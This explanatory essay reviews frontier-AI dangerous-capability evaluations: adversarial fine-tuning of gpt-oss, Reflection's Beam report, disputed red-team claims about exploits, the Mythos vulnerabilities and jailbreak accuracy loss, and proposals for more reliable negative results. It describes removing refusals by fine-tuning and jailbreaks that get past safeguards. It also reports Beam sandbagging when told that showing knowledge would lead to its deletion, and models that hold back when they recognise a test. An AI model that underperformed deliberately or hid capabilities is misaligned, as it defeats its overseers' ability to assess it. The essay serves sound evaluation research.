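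The researchers imagined a group with machine learning expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They played the part of this group, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals almost to zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained one version on biology questions and web research, and another on public capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking tasks.

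Testing only the released model can greatly understate its capability in biology. On a set of long-form questions about making biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%. It still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had created practice material to address that weakness.

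The training made little difference in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level CTF tasks rose slightly, possibly by chance. On OpenAI's five cyber range scenarios, the model never succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues think there was little to gain because the original model had not refused the cyber tasks and web access rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

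They also trained the model on successful solutions from a predecessor of o3, and let it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. Reinforcement learning can fail to bring out an ability that a model never shows, as it did with Greenblatt and colleagues' weakest models. Training on good examples is better at bringing out such abilities, so it is useful evidence that it brought out almost nothing here.

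Repeated attempts would have helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional CTF tasks at least once. Making that many attempts would mainly help an attacker who could fail hundreds of times without alerting anyone.

### Why OpenAI kept gpt-oss below High

The argument depended heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on four SecureBio tests and lower on the cyber tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain, even after this training.

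This is sound only if o3's rating was right, and in biology that was a close call. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, observed that o3 had beaten the experts' scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. It fell short on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in published protocols, and on a newer troubleshooting test that OpenAI added during the study. Much of the case for a rating below High therefore rested on one kind of task. A year later OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High even though it also fell short on this kind of task, so by OpenAI's later practice such a failure does not show that a model is below High.

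OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers already had. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. OpenAI had not fine-tuned these three models, so the comparison probably understated what an attacker could already do with them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. This strengthens OpenAI's claim that the added risk was small, but it does not show that the absolute level of risk was low.

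The study could have underestimated how capable the model can become. Its training data were limited and included no real zero-days, and its scaffolds were basic. OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology text in gpt-oss's original training, and did not test what would happen if someone put it back. This last gap may not matter much, because o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced, performed about as well on biology tests after the same refusal training.

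METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed an early draft of the study and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 but did not act on three that the reviewers had marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the recommendations. By its count, OpenAI carried out eight of these, including five of the six urgent ones, and partly addressed one more. In response to the review, OpenAI added practice data on protocol errors and reran every model on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because the earlier version had overstated performance.

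METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that the decision was holistic. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally beforehand, but it did not share them. Without the thresholds, outsiders could check how well OpenAI had trained and tested the model, but not what score would have changed the rating. By July 2026, OpenAI was publishing the indicative thresholds for its biology tests.

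The review was also limited. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or consider groups with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed one reference to an earlier draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

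### Reflection's Beam

The AI company Reflection released the weights of its model Beam on October 16, 2026, under a license that lets anyone modify it, Turing Post reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates Beam's cybersecurity risk as Limited, meaning that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

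Irregular tested Beam before release and agreed. Beam's average success rate on separate hacking tasks ranged from 43% to 60% by category, and it completed none of the longer attack scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Irregular judged that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks, and that "in its tested form" it did not materially change the threat.

Reflection had also run its own test, with 50 challenges that Irregular supplied. Beam could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only expert one. The best models tested solved 31 of the 50.

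The two results agree, but they are not entirely independent, because Irregular supplied the challenges for both. As Reflection describes them, neither test used a version of Beam trained further for hacking. The phrase "in its tested form" is therefore an important qualification, since it covers only the model that Reflection released, and anyone can now train that model further.

Something other than a lack of skill may have lowered Beam's scores. Most models in Reflection's comparison solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. Beam failed five of them but solved the second-highest number of hard ones. A model that only lacked hacking skill would probably do badly on both. With so few challenges, this pattern may be chance, but Beam might also have refused some tasks or had trouble with its scaffold. Reflection says that it had not tuned the scaffold for cybersecurity and that a stronger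 one could raise the score materially. It does not report how many challenges Beam refused.

Fine-tuning changed little for gpt-oss, and it might change little for Beam. But gpt-oss had never refused its cyber tests, while Reflection trained Beam to refuse cyber requests and removed practical hacking material from its training data. Someone could try to reverse both steps, and until Reflection or an outside group tests this, it is hard to know how much those steps affected Beam's score.

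The gap between knowledge and willingness is clearer in biology. Beam scored 61% on a SecureBio test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models, though four others were within a point or so. But it refused about 65% of a set of high-risk biology requests, while most of the other models refused 36% or less. Reflection then asked 20 people without a science background to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, half using Beam and half using the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6.

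Reflection calls this a slight sign that Beam is safer but acknowledges that the study was too small to be conclusive. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, and most people in both groups scored zero. Even if the difference were real, it could come from Beam's refusals, which fine-tuning might remove while leaving the knowledge in place. A trial with a low-refusal version would better show what someone could do with the public weights.

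Another of Reflection's tests concerned deliberate concealment. When researchers told Beam that showing advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion, it gave measurably more wrong answers. A second AI system monitoring Beam's output detected this with high accuracy. That is more encouraging than the auditors' experience with Cedar, which Taylor and colleagues had trained to underperform without reasoning about it. But the prompt gave Beam an obvious reason to sandbag, and a model that sandbagged without such a prompt might be harder to catch.

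Some evidence also suggests that Beam's Limited rating is correct. FutureSearch reports that Beam ranks 11th of 12 open-weight models on one general index of AI ability. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, closed models began to complete scenarios early in 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too. In this respect, Beam is behind Kimi K3, an open-weight model that attackers can already use.

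Because Reflection defines Limited partly by comparison with such models, the standard rises whenever someone releases a more capable one. A future version of Beam could complete whole attack scenarios and still be no worse than what was already available. Wallace and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should also consider absolute risk, because otherwise a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical without any one of them adding much risk beyond the previous release.

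## Disputed red-team claims: known vulnerabilities and small models

Red teams can be wrong too. A tester may show that a model can do one part of a dangerous task, and readers may take this as proof that it can do the whole task. This happened with a widely cited 2024 study of GPT-4, and again in 2026, when security companies argued that cheap models could find the flaws whose discovery had made Claude Mythos Preview famous. Jailbreak studies have a related problem, because an answer that gets past a model's safeguards can still be wrong.

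### GPT-4 and 15 known vulnerabilities

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested models on "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that are public but still unpatched on some systems. They collected 15 of these, in websites, container software and Python packages, and reproduced them in a sandbox. Their scaffold, only 91 lines of code, gave the model a browser, a terminal, web search, a code interpreter and the published description of the flaw. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%), while nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none.

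The 87% is GPT-4's success rate with five attempts at each flaw (pass@5). With a single attempt, it succeeded 40% of the time. At that rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time, so repetition alone can explain the difference.

The descriptions mattered much more. Without them, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%), although it correctly identified five. An average run cost $3.52, and Fang and colleagues calculated that a successful exploit cost $8.80, compared with an estimated $25 for a human expert. But the $8.80 figure applies only to an attacker who already knows which flaw to use. Five attempts at each of the 15 flaws cost about $264, which paid for exploits of 13 flaws with the descriptions and, if runs cost about the same, one without them.

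Fang and colleagues reported the 7% in their abstract, but others have left it out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still says GPT-4 achieved the 87% "autonomously", and doesn't mention the descriptions or the five attempts.

Critics also objected that exploit code for many of these flaws was already public, so GPT-4 might have found it through web search and copied it. Eleven of the 15 flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data, which makes memorization unlikely for those, and Fang and colleagues point out that many public disclosures don't explain how to carry out the attack. Neither point rules out copying from the web. The drop to 7% doesn't rule it out either, because removing the description took away both the explanation of the flaw and the name to search for. A run with the descriptions but without web search would have shown how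 much GPT-4 relied on searching. Outsiders could not easily check this themselves, because the researchers judged success by hand and, at OpenAI's request, withheld their prompt from the public version.

Even if GPT-4 wrote every exploit itself, the study shows that it could exploit flaws, not that it could find them. OpenAI's current High threshold mentions automating both discovery and exploitation. The 7% result is, if anything, evidence that GPT-4 was below that threshold.

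### Small models and the Mythos vulnerabilities

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several new flaws that Mythos found. Two of them became the main test cases in the dispute that followed.

The simpler vulnerability is in the FreeBSD operating system, which copies data from the network into a space with room for 96 bytes without checking that it fits, though an attacker can send up to 400 bytes. The other, in OpenBSD, is much subtler and went unnoticed for 27 years. OpenBSD compares certain numbers in a way that fails when they are extremely far apart, so it can conclude that a number is both below one limit and above a higher one. An attacker can use this to crash the machine.

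Mythos started from the whole codebase. Anthropic's scaffold had the model rate each file by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. The scaffold then started separate agents on the most promising files, with little more than an instruction to find a vulnerability. The agents could run the program to test their ideas, and a final agent reviewed their reports.

Within days, the security company AISLE tested eight smaller or cheaper models on the two flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, reports that all eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also explained the OpenBSD flaw in full. OpenAI had rated that model below High in cybersecurity even after training it further for hacking, so this result also seemed to contradict a rating.

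But Fort had done most of the searching for the models. Each received only the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained the flaw, along with some background. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, quotes the OpenBSD prompt, which told the models to consider how two comparison operations behave when numbers wrap around. That is the central trick of the flaw. Fort acknowledged the hints and called the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in an autonomous search. Schneier on Security described the smaller model as "also just as good", though it did mention that the model needs more scaffolding. (According to the essay, Bruce Schneier, who writes that blog, is an adviser to AISLE.)

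Fort's defense is that any good scaffold breaks a codebase into small pieces, so in practice a model would be given isolated functions anyway. This is reasonable, but a scaffold can't pick out the flawed piece in advance. It would give the model thousands of functions, and the model would have to correctly classify nearly all of them as safe.

### False alarms

Soon after Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times on each version of the code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code but falsely reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in all six of its runs.

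The value of an alarm depends on both rates:

odds of a flaw after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

With a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 67%, an alarm multiplies the odds that a function is flawed by only 1.5. If one function in 1,000 had a serious flaw, a scan of 1,000 functions would produce one correct alarm and about 666 false ones. The real ratio would probably be better, since the repaired function looks almost exactly like the flawed one and most code does not. Still, all six models detected the flaw, but this is weak evidence of skill because most of them also reported it after the repair.

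Large models also report flaws in code that has already been repaired. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) tested 27 models on whole code repositories. GPT-5.5 was the best at locating flaws but was comparatively prone to this error, which the much weaker GPT-5 Nano rarely made. Some weak models scored well on avoiding the error by barely attempting the task.

### From one function to a whole codebase

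Three other groups tested how much the narrowing helped. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared whole files with single functions. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model divided the right file into sections, and a separate agent examined each one. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave models the right file and tools for reading it, but no hints.

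| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | The function | Opus 4.6: 8 of 8 runs; GPT-5.4: 8 of 8 | Opus 4.6: 1 of 8; GPT-5.4: 0 of 8 |
| Vidoc Security | The file, in sections | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3; GPT-5.4: 3 of 3 | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3; GPT-5.4: 0 of 3 |
| David and Gervais | The file | GPT-5.5: 3 of 3; Kimi K2: 0 of 3 | GPT-5.5: 0 of 3; Kimi K2: 0 of 3 |
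| Semgrep | The file | Opus 4.6: 0 of 8; GPT-5.4: 2 of 8 | Opus 4.6: 0 of 8; GPT-5.4: 0 of 8 |

The groups graded differently, so small differences between rows mean little. Semgrep's OpenBSD column counts only answers that identified all three parts of the flaw. Its FreeBSD column counts answers whose main finding was the right function and a way around its length check. Opus 4.6 did name the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but it reported something else first.

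The contrast is clearest for Kimi K2, which found the FreeBSD flaw when Fort gave it the function but missed it in all three attempts when David and Gervais gave it the file. Across David and Gervais's six test cases, it reported 21 suspected flaws, more than either of the other models, but none was the right one.

Semgrep overclaimed in the other direction. It said in its summary that none of the five models it tested found the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints". Yet Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw every time they were given only the function containing it. That narrows the search a great deal but doesn't reveal what is wrong. Opus 4.6's success on OpenBSD with Vidoc's scaffold supports Fort's view that the system around the model matters. But Vidoc's scaffold split the FreeBSD file into 42 sections, and the company did not report how many false alarms came from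 the other 41.

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the critics by scanning the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. The scaffold had GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, write a briefing on each file, look for flaws and then review its own findings over several rounds. Hundreds of findings remained after these reviews. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and reported several real flaws to FreeBSD, whose maintainers had confirmed some of them by the time Fort published.

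This is much better evidence than the first test. The repeated review also largely fixed the false alarms on the repaired code, which six models now judged correctly in 17 of 18 runs, but the models became less sensitive and found the original flaw in 13 of 18. However, these runs covered only the file known to contain the flaw. Fort did not test whether, in a full scan, the flaw would have ranked among the few dozen findings that people examined. Fort also did not report what share of the examined findings were real, or claim that the scanner had found the OpenBSD flaw.

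### What the dispute leaves standing

Anthropic's evidence has a similar gap. Schneier points out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that without the false-alarm rate of Mythos's unfiltered output, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's examples are representative. Later figures partly fill this gap. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, Mythos produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects, and outside firms confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 they reviewed (90.8%). The unreviewed candidates may be less reliable, because Anthropic's procedure was to send the most severe findings for human review.

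Fort has since argued from public records that Mythos is no better at finding new flaws than cheaper models in a good scaffold. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Fort wrote that Mythos had found one minor flaw in the widely used program curl, and that AISLE then found six it had missed. But AISLE's commercial system uses a range of models, so this result is weak evidence about small ones. The penetration tester's essay cites Firefox as a counterexample, since it fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, 271 of them attributable to Mythos. Counts like these also depend on how much effort each side put into each program. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort concedes that both companies may have unpublished findings.

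Mythos has the clearest lead in exploitation. Fort asked the small models how they would write an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, but did not have them build one. Mythos wrote a working exploit that gives an attacker full control of the server. When Carlini and colleagues had models turn known Firefox flaws into exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times. On ExploitBench, according to the essay, Mythos fully exploited 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 fully exploited one or two. Fort accepts that Mythos may be ahead in exploitation.

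The small-model results therefore don't show that OpenAI underrated gpt-oss-120b, but they suggest that limiting access to Mythos does more to stop people from building exploits than from finding flaws.

### Jailbreaks that produce worse answers

A jailbreak study may count an attack as a success whenever the model doesn't refuse. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, also scores how specific and convincing the answer is. They found that earlier grading methods exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked, and that jailbreaks which got past safety training tended to make the model less capable.

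Even a convincing answer can be wrong, so later work used questions with known answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines the tax as the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when a jailbreak succeeds:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. Losses were generally larger on questions that required more reasoning.

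Suppose a jailbreak gets an answer 90% of the time from a model that is normally right 80% of the time. With a 33% tax, the user gets a correct answer in about 48% of attempts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.67), but a study that counted only refusals would report 90%. With an 8% tax, the user gets a correct answer in about 66% of attempts.

The tax can also lead testers to underrate a model. If a red team has to use a jailbreak to reach a weaker model, poor answers may come from the jailbreak and not from a lack of knowledge. Developers can't rely on the tax to protect their strongest models. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the attack that best evaded safeguards. The loss may be greater on longer tasks, since it averaged 40% in a preliminary test in which the model had to act as an agent.

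### What a demonstration has to report

A demonstration counts against a classification only if outsiders can tell how much of the dangerous task the model did. Testers therefore need to report any human help, including who chose the target. Carlini and colleagues disclose that Mythos found the flaws for several browser exploits by itself and built the first stage, but that people then worked with it to make some of the exploits more severe. Those later stages would be poor evidence that the model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold on zero-day exploits, which excludes human intervention. Testers should also publish their prompts, because even a hint as short as the one about wrapping numbers can give away the hardest step.

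The number of attempts, the cost and the false alarms belong together:

cost per real flaw = (cost of all runs + cost of checking all reports) / number of real flaws.

The run in which Mythos found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but the whole search took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000. That search also produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues give both figures and warn that the lower one "only makes sense with full hindsight". Fort, however, claims a saving of more than a hundredfold by comparing the price of running a cheap model on the right file with the price of Anthropic's whole search.

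Fort's own full scans are a fairer comparison. The model use cost under $100 in total, but that excludes the cost of checking the findings. If each of 40 findings took an expert two hours at $50 an hour, the rate Fang and colleagues assumed, checking would cost $4,000. Under those assumptions, a model with fewer false alarms could be cheaper overall even if it cost ten times as much to run.

Finally, a demonstration needs a baseline without the model, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Fang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with two standard vulnerability scanners, which scored zero, but those programs can't exploit flaws autonomously and could not run on several of the 15 targets. A more useful baseline would have been a person with the same descriptions and web search but no model. The researchers estimated that an expert would need 30 minutes per flaw, but did not test this estimate. If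 exploit code was already online, even someone with much less skill might have exploited the flaws without GPT-4.

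## Proposals for tests that agree with adversarial findings

A developer that rates a model below a threshold usually does so because it looked for a dangerous capability and did not find it. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such negative results more reliable. Evaluators can calculate what a failed search proves, which affects how much each proposal could help.

### What a failed search proves

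Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the value of a test depends on two rates. The detection rate, q₁, is how often the procedure finds the capability in a model that has it. The false-alarm rate, q₀, is how often it seems to find the capability in a model that lacks it, for instance because a grader accepts an exploit that doesn't work.

An attempt therefore fails with probability 1 − q₁ if the capability is present and 1 − q₀ if it is absent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, each failure multiplies the odds that the capability is present by the ratio of these two numbers. After *n* independent failures,

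odds after = odds before × [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur gives the same expression, and its worked examples agree. If a red-team campaign has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, one campaign that finds nothing divides the odds by nine. If the false-alarm rate is 85%, it divides them by only 1.5, because finding nothing would then be unusual for any model and would barely help to tell the two kinds of model apart.

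Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and then 100 attempts to find it fail. If the procedure never gives false alarms, the odds fall from 1 to (1 − q₁)¹⁰⁰:

| Detection rate per attempt | Chance the capability is present after 100 failures | Failures needed to reach odds of 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 44 |
| 2% | 12% | 228 |
| 0.1% | 47.5% | 4,603 |

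A hundred failed attempts to elicit a capability are fairly reassuring if the procedure succeeds once in 50 attempts on a model that has the capability, but nearly worthless if it succeeds once in 1,000. An evaluator who reports only the failures leaves out this success rate, which is the most important number for interpreting them.

The last column comes from Kaur's rule for when the evidence is sufficient. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a regulator should accept a release only when the odds of danger are no higher than 1 to 100.

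These figures assume the attempts are independent, but attempts that share one weak scaffold are not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the scaffold lacks some essential tool, so that no attempt can succeed, and that otherwise each attempt has a 2% chance of success. After 100 failures, the chance that the capability is present is 36%, not 12%. After a million failures it is still 33%, because the evaluator has learned nothing about what would happen with a better scaffold. Much the same happened with GPT-4o on the InterCode-CTF tasks, where a better scaffold helped far more than extra attempts.

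Using different scaffolds helps a great deal. If ten teams each build a scaffold with an independent 50% chance of being inadequate, and each team makes 100 attempts, 1,000 failures reduce the probability to about 0.3%. It stays at 33% if all 1,000 attempts use the same scaffold. In practice, the teams might all make the same mistake, so the benefit would be smaller.

Kaur raises a similar problem with expert red-teaming. An expert who sends a model 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with another person or random seed. Counting each prompt as a trial makes a negative result look far stronger than it is.

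Kaur agrees that a reproduced success is worth far more than a clean result when the question is whether a model can do something at all. Kaur also finds that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than one harmful output. This seems to conflict with the idea that a single success outweighs many failures, but it concerns how often a model misbehaves. The finding compares a model that misbehaves 1% of the time with one that misbehaves 0.5% of the time. The worse model should produce about five harmful outputs from 520 prompts, so a single one also favors the better model, though less strongly than none would.

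### Positive controls

To use the formula, evaluators need the detection rate. They can measure it by running the whole procedure several times on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and counting how often the procedure finds it. Kaur thinks developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report the rate. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) had already recommended checking a procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4, or on a password-locked model trained to hide an ability, but it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

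A positive control can expose several causes of disagreement at once. If a model that can do the task still fails the test, the problem is in the scaffold, the token budget, the grader or the task itself. A control might have revealed much earlier that OpenAI's OPQA test, now retired, contained problems that were impossible under the test conditions.

The extra runs cost money, and a small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the control succeeds in nine of ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. One failure by the new model could then divide the odds by anything from about two to several hundred.

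A control is harder to find for a capability that no model has yet shown. OpenAI had no Critical model in cybersecurity to test against when it rated GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It could now run VulnLMP, the test it used to rule out Critical, on Astra. Sol's failure to produce a complete exploit would be good evidence for its rating if Astra usually produced one, but weak evidence if Astra usually failed too.

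The control also has to resemble the model under test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. If the model under test holds back when it recognizes a test and the control does not, the measured detection rate will be too high.

Laboratory trials could also include a control group advised by a human expert. Only about 6% of the novices in the 2025 virology trial finished the core tasks, with or without AI. Such a group would have shown whether even excellent advice could raise that figure much in eight weeks.

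### Curves over token budgets

Several disputes came down to how long the model could work. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish scores as a curve over token budgets, instead of a single score at one budget. They measure how steeply the curve is still rising at the highest budget tested:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

This gives the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million has a growth of about 10. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything under 1 as nearly flat. On AISI's CTF tasks, all ten models they examined still had growth above 1 at 50 million tokens, so none of those scores was the model's maximum.

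Some curves do flatten as the token budget grows. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. But on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already about 16 million, raising it to 30 million added 0.3 points. On AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, two of five models leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it could get no further and Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

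Testing at a single low budget may also hide progress between generations. On most of the benchmarks, newer models solved harder tasks than older ones and did so more consistently, but many of those solutions came only at large budgets. A developer that keeps the same small budget from year to year could therefore underrate each new model by more than the last.

Plotting a model's success at each budget costs little more than the longest run, because evaluators can read the results for smaller budgets from that run's record. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for security work, recommends this method because it compares the same model on the same attempt. In the study, higher spending brought more successes on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, but no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, which tests defensive work.

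One minor limitation is that a model that knows its budget may pace itself, so its progress 10 million tokens into a 100-million-token run may differ from what it would achieve with only 10 million. Long runs are the most expensive, but their cost is still modest for a developer. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs $85, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $85,000.

A curve depends on the scaffold and rules as well as the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models answer repeatedly raised scores by 25 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and by 9 points when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state such rules alongside the curve. A flat curve may mean only that the scaffold has stopped helping, so this proposal would have helped more with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.

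### Safety margins

Even a careful evaluator will miss improvements that someone discovers later. An example protocol from METR (2024) therefore adds a safety margin. The evaluator measures the model's score, raises it to allow for future elicitation or further training, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. METR designed the protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month.

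METR's elicitation guidelines also distinguish "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if a small fix would remove it on almost any task, as when the model refuses, misreads the format or gives up with most of its budget unspent. The evaluator must correct such failures and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. The evaluator may count real failures, such as mistakes in technical reasoning, after trying to reduce them on a separate set of practice tasks. If GPT-5 failed on the cyber range because it stopped too soon, as OpenAI suspected, these rules would have required OpenAI to fix the problem and rerun the tests, or count the attempts as successes.

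The size of the margin is hard to choose. METR (2024) tried to measure it with 195 tasks, mostly in computing and question answering. OpenAI's additional training had raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then improved the agent with better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the rate to 38%, but the difference could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent, though it expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

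Nine months later, Turtayev and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score on InterCode-CTF from 31% to 93%. An eight-point margin would have been far too small. The two results are compatible, because METR started from a reasonable scaffold and Turtayev and colleagues started from a poor one, but they suggest that no single margin will suit every test. AISI cites research in which the gains from elicitation also varied widely, equalling those from 5 to 20 times more training compute.

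METR proposed making the margin testable. Evaluators would declare that the margin was sufficient and that they knew of no easy way for another team to do much better. Another team would then try, and if it succeeded, future margins could be larger.

With a generous margin, some harmless models will cross the threshold and get safeguards or delays they don't need. METR expected this and thought that a developer in that position should often pause and build a better test. It also recognized that the developer would be under pressure to write a test that gave the answer the developer wanted, and proposed that independent experts examine any replacement.

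### Bounties and deeper access for outsiders

Ten independent scaffolds are much better than one, but a developer's own staff are unlikely to build ten. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes Palisade's attempt to get outsiders to build them for prize money. In March 2025, Palisade opened a hacking contest to both AI agents and people, with 20 challenges and a $7,500 prize pool. It had chosen challenges so that its own 2024 agent could be expected to solve about half.

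Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best placed 20th among 403 registered teams. Palisade's 2024 agent solved 14. One of the four was Palisade's own entry, Claude Code, an off-the-shelf programming agent, with a prompt about CTF challenges. Palisade could therefore have found most of the improvement without a contest. Teams could also choose their own models, so the results don't measure how much anyone improved a particular model's performance.

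A larger contest later that month is better evidence for the proposal, because it shows the sort of oversight a second team can reveal. Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an outside team's agent, solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two thirds of the challenges required interacting with other machines, which Palisade hadn't designed its software to do.

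Recruitment was the weak point. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI for hacking, and none accepted, although one it had not invited came forward. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent, so even the whole prize pool would have paid them only $15 an hour, though another entrant also solved 19 challenges in the first contest after 17 hours' work. A bounty this small attracts people who want publicity or enjoy the problem, while a criminal group with a valuable target might try harder. AISI has also offered a bounty that pays for new evaluations and agent scaffolds instead of a place on a leaderboard.

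Ordinary CTF contests may no longer be hard enough for this. *Cybersecurity AI* (Veas Chavez, del Mundo de Torres and Turiel, 2025) calls the standard format a "solved game" for well-built agents and recommends contests in which teams attack and defend live systems. "Solved" was an exaggeration at the time, since the paper's table shows CAI capturing 30 of 77 flags in the larger contest and finishing 859th. It is closer to the truth now that OpenAI has had to replace its professional CTF tasks. A bounty for biology would be much harder to run, because the organizer would be paying strangers to find dangerous instructions.

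Some elicitation is possible only with the developer's help. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends giving red teams versions of a model that need no jailbreaking, and letting them add tools or fine-tune the model. Developers already do some of this. SecureBio and Irregular both tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access for outside evaluators. The highest includes custom fine-tuning and white-box access, which lets testers examine a model's internal activity. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, but the paper describes the middle level as clearly feasible for companies.

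Letting an outside team fine-tune the model would address refusals and deliberate underperformance, which outsiders can't reliably overcome with prompts. In the gpt-oss study, fine-tuning made a large difference to the model's biology score on questions it had refused, but almost none to its hacking performance. The main drawback is the security risk, since the outside team would be producing a more dangerous version of the model, presumably on the developer's own servers.

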